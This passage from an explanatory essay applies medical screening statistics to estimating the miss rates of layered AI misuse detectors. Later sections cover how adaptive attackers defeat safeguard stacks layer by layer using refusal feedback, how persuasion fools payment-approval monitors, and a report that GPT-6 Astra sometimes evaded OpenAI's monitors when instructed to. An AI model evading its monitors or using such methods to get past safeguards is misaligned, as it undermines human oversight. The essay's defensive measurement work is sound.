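The developer sees only the four middle rows of counts, which are the same in both cases. Yet under the OR rule, the pair catches 96% of harmful exchanges in one case and 60% in the other.

Adding a third population doesn't help, even though it adds three equations and only one unknown, for a total of nine of each. The new equations repeat information that the first two populations already supplied. If a second group of accounts had half as much harm, both explanations would predict 160 exchanges flagged by both detectors and 40 flagged by each alone. Their predictions would also match for any further groups.

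With more tests, analysts can fit models that allow for particular kinds of dependence, but they must still choose between those models. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the wrong choice biases estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which model is wrong. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer.

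A poor fit sometimes reveals that a model has wrongly ignored dependence between tests. In Mathevon and colleagues' sheep data, models that ignored dependence between the blood tests and the faecal test gave higher estimates of accuracy but fitted worse. The direction of the error is also often predictable. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that ignoring a positive association makes tests look more accurate than they are. Detectors that share blind spots would therefore tend to look better than they should.

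The independence assumption is even more fragile for AI detectors because harmful exchanges are so rare. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless exchanges, a phi of only 0.001 between their false flags would add 99 joint flags a day in the running example, about as many as all 100 harmful exchanges could produce. An analyst who assumed independence could mistake those extra flags for harmful exchanges.

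Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result for panels of language models. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every base rate from 0% to 100%. This is because the models might produce the same pattern of answers for harmful and harmless cases, which would make their answers uninformative. Chen and colleagues recover useful limits by adding outside evidence. For example, if a developer could show that the stack catches at least half of all harmful exchanges, its 86 daily flags would imply at most 172 harmful exchanges a day.

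Outside evidence can also come from applying the reference standard to some cases. Albert and Dodd found in a later paper that checking even a small percentage of cases this way made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence, according to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency. When harm is very rare, though, a small random sample may contain no harmful cases.

### How many clean audits are enough

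Random audits of passed exchanges require no assumption about how the detectors err. If a share r of passed exchanges is harmful, the probability that n random audits find no harmful exchange is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−r × n). This probability falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. If n audits find no harmful exchange, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

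By this rule, 300,000 clean audits bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, which is the same as the base rate in the running example and would allow 100 misses a day. Lowering the bound to the stack's actual rate of 19 in 10 million takes about 1.6 million clean audits, or roughly a year's work for 30 people at two minutes per audit.

*SemReuse* (2026), which describes a system for reusing language-model results in database queries, uses a similar calculation to guarantee a minimum sensitivity by sampling items the system has discarded. To show a sensitivity of at least t, a system that has found G true cases can have missed at most G × (1 − t)/t. With the stack's 81 catches a day, this gives the following requirements.

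| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Misses allowed a day | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 | 370,000 |
| 81% | 19 | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3 million |
| 99% | 0.8 | 37 million |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that no audit finds a miss. If the stack does miss 19 exchanges a day, 1.6 million audits should find about three of them, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. The developer would then have to estimate the rate from the misses found. Finding 25, enough for a standard error of about 20%, would take around 13 million audits, which is more than a day's traffic.

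These estimates also assume that auditors make no mistakes. If auditors wrongly labelled 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, they would report about 160 false discoveries in 1.6 million audits, so every discovery would need a second opinion. Overlooked cases are worse, because nobody rechecks a clean audit. If auditors catch only 70% of the harmful exchanges they read, which is plausible given how often people miss rare targets, the developer needs 1.4 times as many clean audits to establish the same bound.

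Another common mistake is to check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which somebody recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. They also describe a wider interval designed for repeated checking, which contained the true value at every check in 99.5%. This interval requires the audited system and its tasks to stay the same. If a developer retrains a classifier halfway through, the audit combines results from two different stacks.

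### Audits weighted towards suspicious passes

In a random audit, nearly all the exchanges that auditors read are obviously harmless. A weighted audit samples more heavily from the suspicious exchanges that the detectors passed, then weights each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection. If auditors read one in ten exchanges of a certain kind, each miss they find there counts as ten. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses this design to check a model that looks for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. It samples most heavily where the model's probability is between 0.30 and 0.95, because most of the errors are there.

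In the three-stage stack, the stage at which an exchange passed is already a useful guide to suspicion.

| Cleared by | Exchanges a day | Harmful exchanges among them | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen | 9.5 million | 5 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Classifier | 499,500 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Human reviewer | 504 | 9 | 1 in 56 |

Expert auditors could find nearly half of the day's misses by reading all 504 exchanges that the reviewers cleared. If they also read 10,000 random exchanges from each of the other two groups every day, after a month they would have read about 615,000 exchanges and found about 270 misses by the reviewers and 3 by the classifier. A uniform audit of the same size would find one miss on average. The developer can estimate overall sensitivity from the weighted audit by applying Begg and Greenes's correction to each group separately. *Adjusting for verification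 bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the equivalent method for patients who have had several screening tests.

The cheap screen's misses remain almost unmeasured. The auditors would have read 300,000 of its passes and probably found no misses, but by the rule of three there could still be up to 95 a day. Weighted audits are therefore good at finding misses that some detector scored as somewhat suspicious, but do little to rule out misses that every detector scored as harmless. A detector from outside the stack could select some of the screen's passes for closer inspection, if it doesn't share the screen's blind spots.

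The estimate is unbiased as long as every pass has a known chance of selection above zero, even if the suspicion score is poor, but a poor score can waste checks. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns checks on outsourced model training, simulated deviations that left no trace in the signals used to direct the audit. Weighted sampling then needed more checks than uniform sampling, because it directed many of them to steps without deviations.

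### Planted cases

A developer can also insert known harmful exchanges into the traffic and count how many the stack catches, which avoids having to search for rare cases. With 300 planted exchanges and a true sensitivity of 81%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. Matching that precision with random audits would take millions of them.

The method depends on the planted cases being as hard to catch as real ones. They don't need to be as rare, since Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when only the share of positive cases changes and the judge's error rates stay the same. But if the planted cases are blatant and the stack catches 95% of them, the developer will make the mistake described earlier and infer 4 misses a day instead of 19. Planting more cases would make that estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

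Human reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases. Planting many cases would also make harm more common in the queue, and reviewers may become more attentive as a result. The measured sensitivity would then be higher than their sensitivity on days without planted cases. That may be a good reason to keep planting them, but the developer shouldn't apply the measured figure to periods without them.

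### Independent reports of harm

Victims, police forces or other companies may report harm that investigators can trace to particular exchanges. If the stack had flagged 8 out of 10 such exchanges, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. Here the reports act as a second detector, and the estimate again assumes independence, meaning that the stack is equally likely to catch harm that people report and harm they don't.

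Statisticians call this kind of estimate capture-recapture, after marking wild animals and seeing how many reappear in a second catch. Fanshawe and colleagues describe versions for studies in which only people with at least one positive test receive the reference standard. They replace the assumption of independence with other constraints, such as the same odds ratio between the tests in sick and healthy people. Researchers cannot confirm such a constraint from the data, because they never checked the true condition of people who were negative on both tests.

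A more basic problem is that a blocked exchange usually causes no harm for anyone to report. Nearly all reported cases will therefore be misses, and the stack's sensitivity calculated from them will be close to zero. Reports can give a fair estimate of sensitivity only if the stack was running in the background without blocking anything, as Anthropic's system was in December 2025. In normal operation, reports give only a minimum number of misses, because much harm may never be reported or traced to an exchange.

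## What changes when an adversary responds to the detectors

Estimates of sensitivity assume a fixed mix of easy and hard cases among harmful exchanges. A fixed mix is a reasonable assumption for most diseases, since a tumour doesn't change in response to a better scanner, but it is less reasonable for AI misuse. An adaptive adversary chooses or changes what they submit in response to the detectors, so the mix of cases depends on the detector stack that the developer is measuring.

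In the earlier example of blunt and disguised requests, each of the two building methods missed 2% of one kind and 18% of the other. An adversary who has noticed a detector's weakness sends only the kind it misses more often.

| Stack under the OR rule | Miss rate over the fixed mix | Miss rate when the adversary chooses the kind |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 18% |
| Two detectors built by the same method | 1.64% | 3.24% |
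| One detector built by each method | 0.36% | 0.36% |

In Eckhardt and Lee's notation, a screening programme's miss rate is E[θ], the average of the difficulty θ(x) over exchanges x. A well-informed adversary can raise the miss rate they face close to the maximum of θ(x) over all the exchanges that would serve their purpose. Mixing methods helps against such an adversary because neither kind of request then gets through easily.

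A detector's maximum miss rate can be much higher than its average. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of 300 prompts that an automated attacker had optimised against it. A simpler filter, using the same threshold for both types of attack, blocked every prompt from one and none from the other.

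### Repeated attempts

A patient usually takes a screening test once per round, but an attacker can try again within seconds. If each try gets past the stack with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. The calculation is the same as for false flags accumulating over a long conversation, with the miss rate in place of the false-flag rate.

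How much an attacker gains by repeating an attack depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being missed, repeating it raises the chance that at least one gets through. But a 1% miss rate could also mean that one attacker in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do, in which case the 99 gain nothing by trying again. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it how much persistence will achieve.

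A test can measure the effect of persistence by allowing the attacker a fixed number of attempts. In one of its evaluations, OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks. The security company Gray Swan also tested how well the model resists malicious instructions planted in material it reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. If every scenario were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. Scenarios surely differ in difficulty, so the average chance per attempt is higher, because repeated successes on an easy scenario count only once in the 15-attempt figure.

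### What a ban does to the sum

The 63% figure leaves out any penalty for failed tries. Suppose instead that the service closes an account at its first flag. With a 1% miss rate, an attacker then needs about 100 accounts on average for one success. If each account costs c to set up and the miss rate is m, the expected cost of a success is roughly c / m, or $500 for $5 accounts.

In this calculation, the number of accounts an attacker needs per success is inversely proportional to the stack's miss rate. The attacker needs only about 10 accounts per success against a stack that misses 10% of harmful requests, and about 5 against the three-stage stack in the earlier example, which misses 19%.

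Closing accounts at the first flag is tolerable only if false flags are very rare. A developer can soften the rule and keep much of its effect. Suppose the service blocks 99% of harmful requests but closes the account only in the 81% of cases where the evidence is strong. An attacker then uses about 82 accounts for each success. If the service instead closes an account at its third flag, the attacker can fail three times on each account and uses about 33 accounts for each success.

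This calculation depends on how easily a banned person can come back. If new accounts are free and the developer can't link them to old ones, c is close to zero and the attacker has unlimited tries again. Identity checks or payment requirements can therefore improve the stack as much as a better classifier, although they also burden honest users. Someone who can practise on a copy of a detector loses no accounts by failing, so the calculation covers only tries against the live service.

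### The base rate responds too

A better medical test doesn't change the number of sick people, at least at first, but a better detector can increase the number of harmful exchanges when attackers are persistent. Suppose 10 attackers a day each keep trying until they get one harmful answer.

| Miss rate | Each attacker gives up after | Harmful exchanges a day | Successes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
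| 10% | Never | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | Never | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 tries | 88 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 20 tries | 182 | 1.8 |

The first row matches the running example. If the miss rate falls to a tenth, attackers who never give up send ten times as much harmful traffic and cause the same harm as before. The developer's figures would still look excellent, because sensitivity would rise from 90% to 99% and, at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of correct flags would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. In the more realistic case where attackers give up after 20 tries, the better detector reduces harm by a factor of about 5 instead of 10.

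Detectors can also lower the base rate by deterring people. If an attacker must spend $500 on accounts for each success, people who value a success at less than that have no reason to start. The people who remain have more money, skill or determination, so the stack's measured sensitivity may fall even as total harm falls. A developer who judged the stack by sensitivity alone could conclude that it was getting worse.

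Some of those who leave will go to another company's service or to a model they can run themselves. Others will stay and switch to a kind of request that the detectors don't cover. This displacement lowers the number of flags on the original service, but it lowers the harm in the world by less, or possibly not at all. The provider can't tell from its own data whether people were displaced or deterred.

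### How feedback speeds up the search

So far, the attacker has learned from each failed attempt only that it failed. This is like trying to open a lock with seven two-position switches when only one of the 128 settings works. With no feedback until the lock opens, a person needs about 64 tries on average. If the lock shows how many switches are right after each try, 8 tries are enough to identify the correct setting.

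An attacker learns a little from each refusal, and a service can easily give away more. Suppose two layers each pass 1% of tries and err independently. A blind search needs about 10,000 tries to get past both. If the service reveals which layer blocked a request, an attacker may be able to defeat the layers one at a time, which could take about 200 tries in total. Each extra layer then adds to the number of tries needed instead of multiplying it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 study by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a pipeline of safeguards stage by stage. A developer therefore has good reason to give the same response whichever layer blocks a request, even though legitimate users would often like to know why they were refused.

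Feedback from a detector doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) showed an automated attacker how confident Claude Opus 5.5 said it was in its verdicts on payments. On one target, the attacker raised the stated probability of the verdict it wanted from 0.34 to 0.84, but none of the 640 verdicts in the final test for that attacker changed in its favour. A score that an attacker can raise may still be a poor guide to the decision. The search cost only about $76, so a longer one might have done better.

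### Correlation as a result of the search

The correlations in the earlier sections came from cases that happened to be hard for several detectors. An attacker trying to get past the whole stack looks for such cases on purpose. In the earlier mixture, 5% of harmful exchanges were invisible to every detector, and a stack of five let through 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day. If the attackers learn which kind is invisible and all switch to it, the same stack lets through all 100. A joint miss rate measured before the switch would not have predicted this, even though the detectors stayed the same.

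Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that the theory of redundant components stops applying once an adversary responds to the detectors. The theory assumes that the demands on a system follow a fixed distribution, even if unknown, whereas an adversary chooses them. They recommend reporting which adversary was used alongside any estimate of a stack's diversity, and treating an estimate from a weak adversary as an upper limit.

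Phi then matters less than whether any single harmful input gets past all the detectors and how long an attacker would take to find it. A random sample of harmful traffic provides little evidence about either, because an input that nobody has thought of yet is absent from the sample but may become the most common one a week after somebody discovers it.

### Microbes that escape their tests

Medicine has a slower version of this problem, which arises without intent. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* (Steensels, Vankeerberghen and De Beenhouwer, 2013) describes a case from the Swedish county of Halland, where the number of chlamydia cases fell unexpectedly by 25% in 2006. Two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, ran a second test alongside the usual one, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the second. Both were PCR tests, which detect a microbe by copying a chosen stretch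 of its DNA. A new variant of the bacterium had lost 377 letters of DNA, including the stretch that the routine test was designed to copy.

That test came from Abbott. Roche's test targeted the same deleted region, so running the two in parallel would still have missed the variant. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different stretch of DNA and still detected it. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared counties that used different tests. The table gives the share of chlamydia tests that were positive in the first half of each year.

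| Tests used | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Laboratories later checked positive samples with methods that could identify the variant. The variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in counties that had used the tests that missed it, and 7% to 19% in the other counties. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. After laboratories changed their tests, reported cases in Sweden rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, which *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* describes as a catch-up effect.

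The variant probably spread because people with a false negative result went untreated and passed the infection on, while people with the ordinary strain received antibiotics. A Finnish investigation, *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, states that the failed tests gave the variant a selective advantage and that it may have spread in about five years. Herrmann and colleagues were more cautious and left open whether the variant had some further advantage.

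Laboratories could see these misses in their own results only as a fall in positives. Comparison with a different test revealed the cause. An AI developer who sees flags decline has the same difficulty, because harm may have become rarer or a detector may have started missing it. Running a differently built detector on the same traffic is one way to find out which.

Malaria is a larger example. Many rapid tests detect HRP2, a protein produced by most of the parasites that cause the deadliest form of malaria. Some parasites have lost the gene for it. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports such parasites in 21 of 26 patients at one Eritrean hospital and 10 of 24 at another, and concludes that they probably arose in Eritrea by selection. Eritrea became the first African country to abandon HRP2 tests nationwide. WHO (2026) cites studies and surveys of these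 deletions in 46 countries and says that tests missed up to 80% of cases in Horn of Africa countries.

*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found these parasites in samples from before the tests were in wide use, so the tests need not have created them. Selection only needs a rare variant that already exists. *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* reports that 9.4% of parasites across three zones still lacked the gene two years after Eritrea's switch. That is lower than at the two hospitals, but the places differ, so the figures don't show how much the switch achieved.

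### A second target

Manufacturers responded to the Swedish variant by adding a second genetic target to their tests, Abbott in January 2008 and Roche in June. The tests now apply the OR rule internally, so a bacterium must lose both stretches of DNA to escape. Steensels and colleagues, whose laboratory had missed infections with several other microbes in the same way, decided to replace all their single-target tests. They recommend choosing genes that the microbe needs to survive. WHO applied the same logic to malaria in April 2026, when it approved three tests for a different protein, which the parasite "cannot easily shed". It recommends switching to such tests once the gene deletions cause more than 5% of cases to be missed.

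The equivalent for an AI stack is a detector that relies on something a harmful exchange must contain. The dangerous content of the answer is a better candidate than wording, which Karne's results on indirect requests showed to be a poor one. Removing or distorting that content to get past a detector may also make the answer less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks on an earlier generation of classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, compared with 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. They found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

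A new target can also fail. In 2019, a second chlamydia variant, which escaped a different company's test, appeared in Finland. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the test had missed 2 of 158 positive cases in one Swedish county. This time laboratories noticed the variant while it was still rare there.

The comparison with microbes has limits. Bacteria mutate by chance, and a variant spreads over years through the people whom the test has missed. A person can look for gaps in a detector, make a hundred deliberate changes in an afternoon and tell others which one worked. Unlike a bacterium, though, a person can be deterred if the attempt doesn't seem worth the risk or the money.

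### Three questions about one stack

An attacker also changes what it means for two detectors to "fail together". Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people tend to treat as one.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Whether the same harmful behaviours are vulnerable | Attack each detector separately and compare which behaviours get through |
| Whether two detectors miss the same input | Give both detectors identical prompts |
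| Whether the whole stack fails | Attack the assembled stack |

None of these quantities limits the others. An attacker might get the same harmful answer past detector A with one prompt and past detector B with another, while each detector would catch the prompt that got past the other. The first quantity would then be high and the second low. The opposite can also happen, if one set of prompts gets past both detectors but separate attacks succeed on different behaviours. The first two quantities don't determine the third either. A prompt that gets past every detector at once may be much harder to find, and some layers also change the input or the answer, so later layers don't receive what they received when tested alone.

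Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open-weight model, using 100 harmful requests. When they attacked the safeguards separately, the results for most pairs had a phi of about 0.5 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a similar phi of 0.62, mainly because some behaviours were easier to elicit than others. The measured overlap was therefore no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness.

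The second measurement could mislead in a different way. Two of the safeguards had a phi of 1 on 800 shared prompts because neither had blocked anything. Scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts immediately showed this.

For the third, they attacked assembled stacks and compared the results with an estimate based on the separate attacks. The estimate counted a behaviour as vulnerable only if it had got past every layer.

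| Stack | Estimate from single layers | Best single layer | Measured on the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the strongest | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |

The first row has too few successes to show a difference. In the second row, the whole stack let through ten percentage points more than estimated, and its improvement over the best single layer was less than half the estimate. Four pairs of safeguards showed gaps of 7 to 9 points, and none of these pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On a second model, the six layers let through 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3%.

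Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but luck in the search probably explains much of it. An attack that succeeds 74% of the time on the unprotected model, with a phi of 0.62 between runs, would succeed in both of two runs on about 67% of behaviours. Composing the results for two safeguards that do nothing would therefore give an estimate of 67% when the true figure is 74%. That seven-point difference is about the size of the gap they found for pairs. Under either explanation, the composed estimate is too low, so a developer should attack the assembled stack.

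Interactions between layers are easier to see in the false refusals. The test used a hard set of 100 harmless requests, built to resemble the harmful ones. Each safeguard refused some of these requests by itself, and their refusals together covered 60 of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

The performance of the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, also depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of attacks from the first automated attacker and 19% from a second, which used about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer who had tested with only the first would have underestimated the second's success rate about sixfold. The models were small and old and the attacks single-turn, so these percentages don't carry over to current services, but the reasons for keeping the three quantities apart still apply.

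### What one success in 198,000 attempts measures

Anthropic reports that people paid to attack its latest classifier system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This figure measures how often attempts found a vulnerability, not how often the system misses harmful exchanges. If it were the miss rate, a stack receiving 100 harmful exchanges a day would miss one about every five and a half years.

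That reading is wrong for several reasons. The attempts were steps in a search, many of them presumably variations on the same idea, rather than a sample of harmful exchanges. The success was also more than a single missed exchange. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed by their scoring as an unprotected model's, so an attempt that extracted only one dangerous answer did not count. And once an attacker has found a method that works, their next attempt may have a high chance of success.

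The count does measure effort. The testing took an estimated 1,736 hours in total, and the person who found the vulnerability needed 30 hours. These measures of effort allow a rough comparison with the three earlier systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
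| Cascade with a small language model | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but one event is very little evidence. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last rate would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The systems also guarded different models, and the payments and questions changed.

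The result also depends on who searches for jailbreaks. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak (one method that works on all the target questions) for the third system. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A count of zero shows only that a group with particular skills and incentives did not succeed in the time it spent.

### Lists instead of probabilities

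If an attacker chooses which detectors fail together, a developer can ask which combinations are possible instead of how probable each one is. Zanolini takes this approach from distributed computing, where engineers list the sets of machines that might fail at the same time and design a system that keeps working if any set on the list fails.

The test case is an AI agent that pays invoices. Twelve monitors check each payment before it goes through. Each monitor is one of four small language models reading one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. An attacker can fool monitors into approving a fraud or into blocking a correct payment, and Zanolini keeps a separate list for each.

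The two lists determine whether any rule can accept all correct payments and block all frauds under these attacks. Suppose an attack on a correct payment leaves only two monitors approving it. A rule that never blocks correct payments must accept those two approvals. But if another attack can fool the same two monitors into approving a fraud, the rule will let the fraud through, because the approvals are the same in both cases. A rule can therefore avoid both errors only if no set from the first list combines with a set from the second to include every monitor.

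When an attack got a fraud approved in the measurements, it reliably fooled only monitors that read the same source. This suggests paying only if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. On attacks held back for testing, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule based on counting or weighting votes and 57% for a simple majority. The two-source rule and the best vote-based rule each approved about 0.1% of frauds, so the gain didn't come from looser checking.

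However, the worst-case test failed by the criterion Zanolini had fixed before collecting the data. One attack made ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments. The other two both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud, so no rule over the twelve monitors can withstand every attack in the study. Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compares the payment's details with the company's record, solved the problem for the attacks measured. Persuasive text doesn't affect this program, but a false record would. Yang's rules for agent actions were useful for a similar reason.

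A list of this kind needs no estimate of phi and no assumption about how often each attack occurs, but it is only as complete as the search behind it. When Zanolini replayed older attacks on new payments, one of them fooled a set of monitors that was not on the list. The rule also needs independent records to check against, which exist for a payment but not for the intentions of someone asking a chatbot about chemistry. The rule matters less for stronger monitors. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly all the persuasion that misled the small models, and when three such models read different sources, counting votes did as well as counting sources.

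The adversary may also be the model under observation, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to.

### Cost, skill and fast repair

The better argument developers make for stacking detectors is that every layer adds to the time, skill and money an attack requires. They seldom claim that the layers stop everyone. The evidence supports the argument. In Anthropic's counts, experienced people worked for days to find a single method, and bans can make each failure a serious setback. Many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience, and those who need several successes must repeat the effort. The argument is weaker against a well-funded group, and weaker still once somebody publishes a working method, because others can then use it without having to find their own.

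A bypass's value to attackers also depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose attackers need 60 days to find a new bypass after each repair. If the developer fixes each one within 3 days, the service is vulnerable about 5% of the time. If repair takes 30 days, it is vulnerable a third of the time. In this example, repairing ten times faster reduces the vulnerable time about as much as making a bypass many times harder to find. OpenAI repairs the weaknesses that its internal and external testers report, then checks new models against bypasses from earlier rounds. These regression tests prevent old failures from returning but can't reveal new ones.

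Repair can begin only after someone notices the bypass. The Swedish chlamydia variant probably emerged between 2000 and 2002, but researchers didn't identify it until 2006. Some counties then changed their tests within months, and redesigned tests were available by 2008, so most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. An AI developer can shorten that delay by paying outsiders to report bypasses and by auditing exchanges that the detectors passed. After a repair, the developer can run the improved detector over stored exchanges, which may show who had already used the bypass and how often.

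## When the remaining risk is acceptable

Audits and quick repairs reduce the number of harmful exchanges that get past a stack, but some will always get through. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce risks to "precisely zero" and argues that the right choices can make them very small. Developers therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which depends on more than the miss rate.

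### The size of the residual risk

Residual risk is the expected harm from cases that get through the whole stack. It is the product of four factors:

residual risk = N × b × M × H

Here N is the number of cases in a period, b the base rate, M the joint miss rate and H the expected harm from one missed case. In the running example, N × b is 100 harmful exchanges a day. With a joint miss rate of 1%, one gets through each day, or 365 a year. The table gives two invented versions of the harm a miss can cause.

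| | Many small harms | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a miss | A scam that costs someone $1,000 | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster |
| Expected harm per miss | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Residual risk per year | $365,000 | $3.65 billion |
| Chance of a disaster within a year | None | 3.6% |

The stack is the same in both columns. A large company could compensate every scam victim and barely notice the cost, but few people would accept a 1 in 28 chance of a disaster every year. The scale of the second column is plausible, since one of the catastrophic scenarios in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences.

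The scams and the disaster differ in more than expected harm. If each miss had only a 1 in 100 million chance of causing the disaster, both columns would show a residual risk of $365,000 a year. But scams happen at a steady rate, so the developer can count them and tighten the stack when losses rise. The disaster would give no warning in the years before it happened, and no company could pay for it afterwards.

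Suppose the developer wants to cut the yearly chance of disaster from 3.6% to 1 in 10,000. If each miss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, the stack can miss only one of the year's 36,500 harmful exchanges. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is that low would take testing the stack on about 110,000 known harmful exchanges without a miss.

H is also easy to underestimate, because it must be the average harm of the cases that the stack misses, not of all harmful cases. Suppose 99 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges would each cause $1,000 of damage and the other, from a skilled attacker, would cause $1 million. If the stack misses only the skilled attacker's exchange, its miss rate is 1%, but it lets through 91% of the harm.

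### When to act on a suspicion

Doctors often have to treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Let B be the benefit of acting on a harmful case, C the cost of acting on a harmless one, and p the probability that the case is harmful. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

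act if p > C / (B + C)

The threshold depends on the action as well as the harm. The next table uses the three-stage stack from the section on serial testing, where about 0.02% of flags were correct at the first stage, 15% at the second and 94% at the third. It assumes acting on a harmful exchange prevents $10,000 of damage. The costs are again invented.

| Action | Cost if the user is innocent | Action threshold | First stage whose flags exceed it |
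|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | $1 | 0.01% | Cheap screen |
| Close the account | $1,000 | 9% | Classifier |
| Report the user to the police | $100,000 | 91% | Human reviewer |

By these figures, refusing every exchange that the first screen flags would do more good than harm, even with more than 5,000 wrong refusals for each correct one. Sending the flagged exchanges to the classifier is better still. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes this option using two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor leaves the patient untreated below the lower threshold, treats immediately above the upper one, and orders another test in between. Google DeepMind's cascade has the same structure, with a language model as the further test.

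The threshold also applies to exchanges that the stack passes. The model should answer one only if its probability of harm is below C / (B + C). The three-stage stack misses 19 harmful exchanges a day, so about 1 in 526,000 of the exchanges it passes is harmful. That is far below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 that applies when a miss costs $10,000. If a miss costs $10 million on average, as in the catastrophe column, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 million. Every pass is then above it, so under this rule the developer should refuse everything, which means withholding the model.

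With those values, the service breaks even at a joint miss rate of 1%, where 10 million exchanges worth $1 each offset one missed harmful exchange with an average cost of $10 million. The stack with that miss rate is the one that had a 3.6% yearly chance of disaster. A favourable balance is a weak argument for accepting a catastrophic risk, because the benefits go to the users and the company while most of the disaster's victims would be other people.

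### Comparing stacks by net benefit

A developer choosing between two stacks can use the same weights. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit for comparing medical prediction models. Each true positive counts as 1, and each false positive counts against the model by the odds at the action threshold. With a threshold of C / (B + C), those odds are C / B, so

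net benefit = (true positives − false positives × C / B) / number of cases

The table leaves out the division and gives daily totals for the running example. A net benefit of 80 is worth as much as catching 80 harmful exchanges with no false flags.

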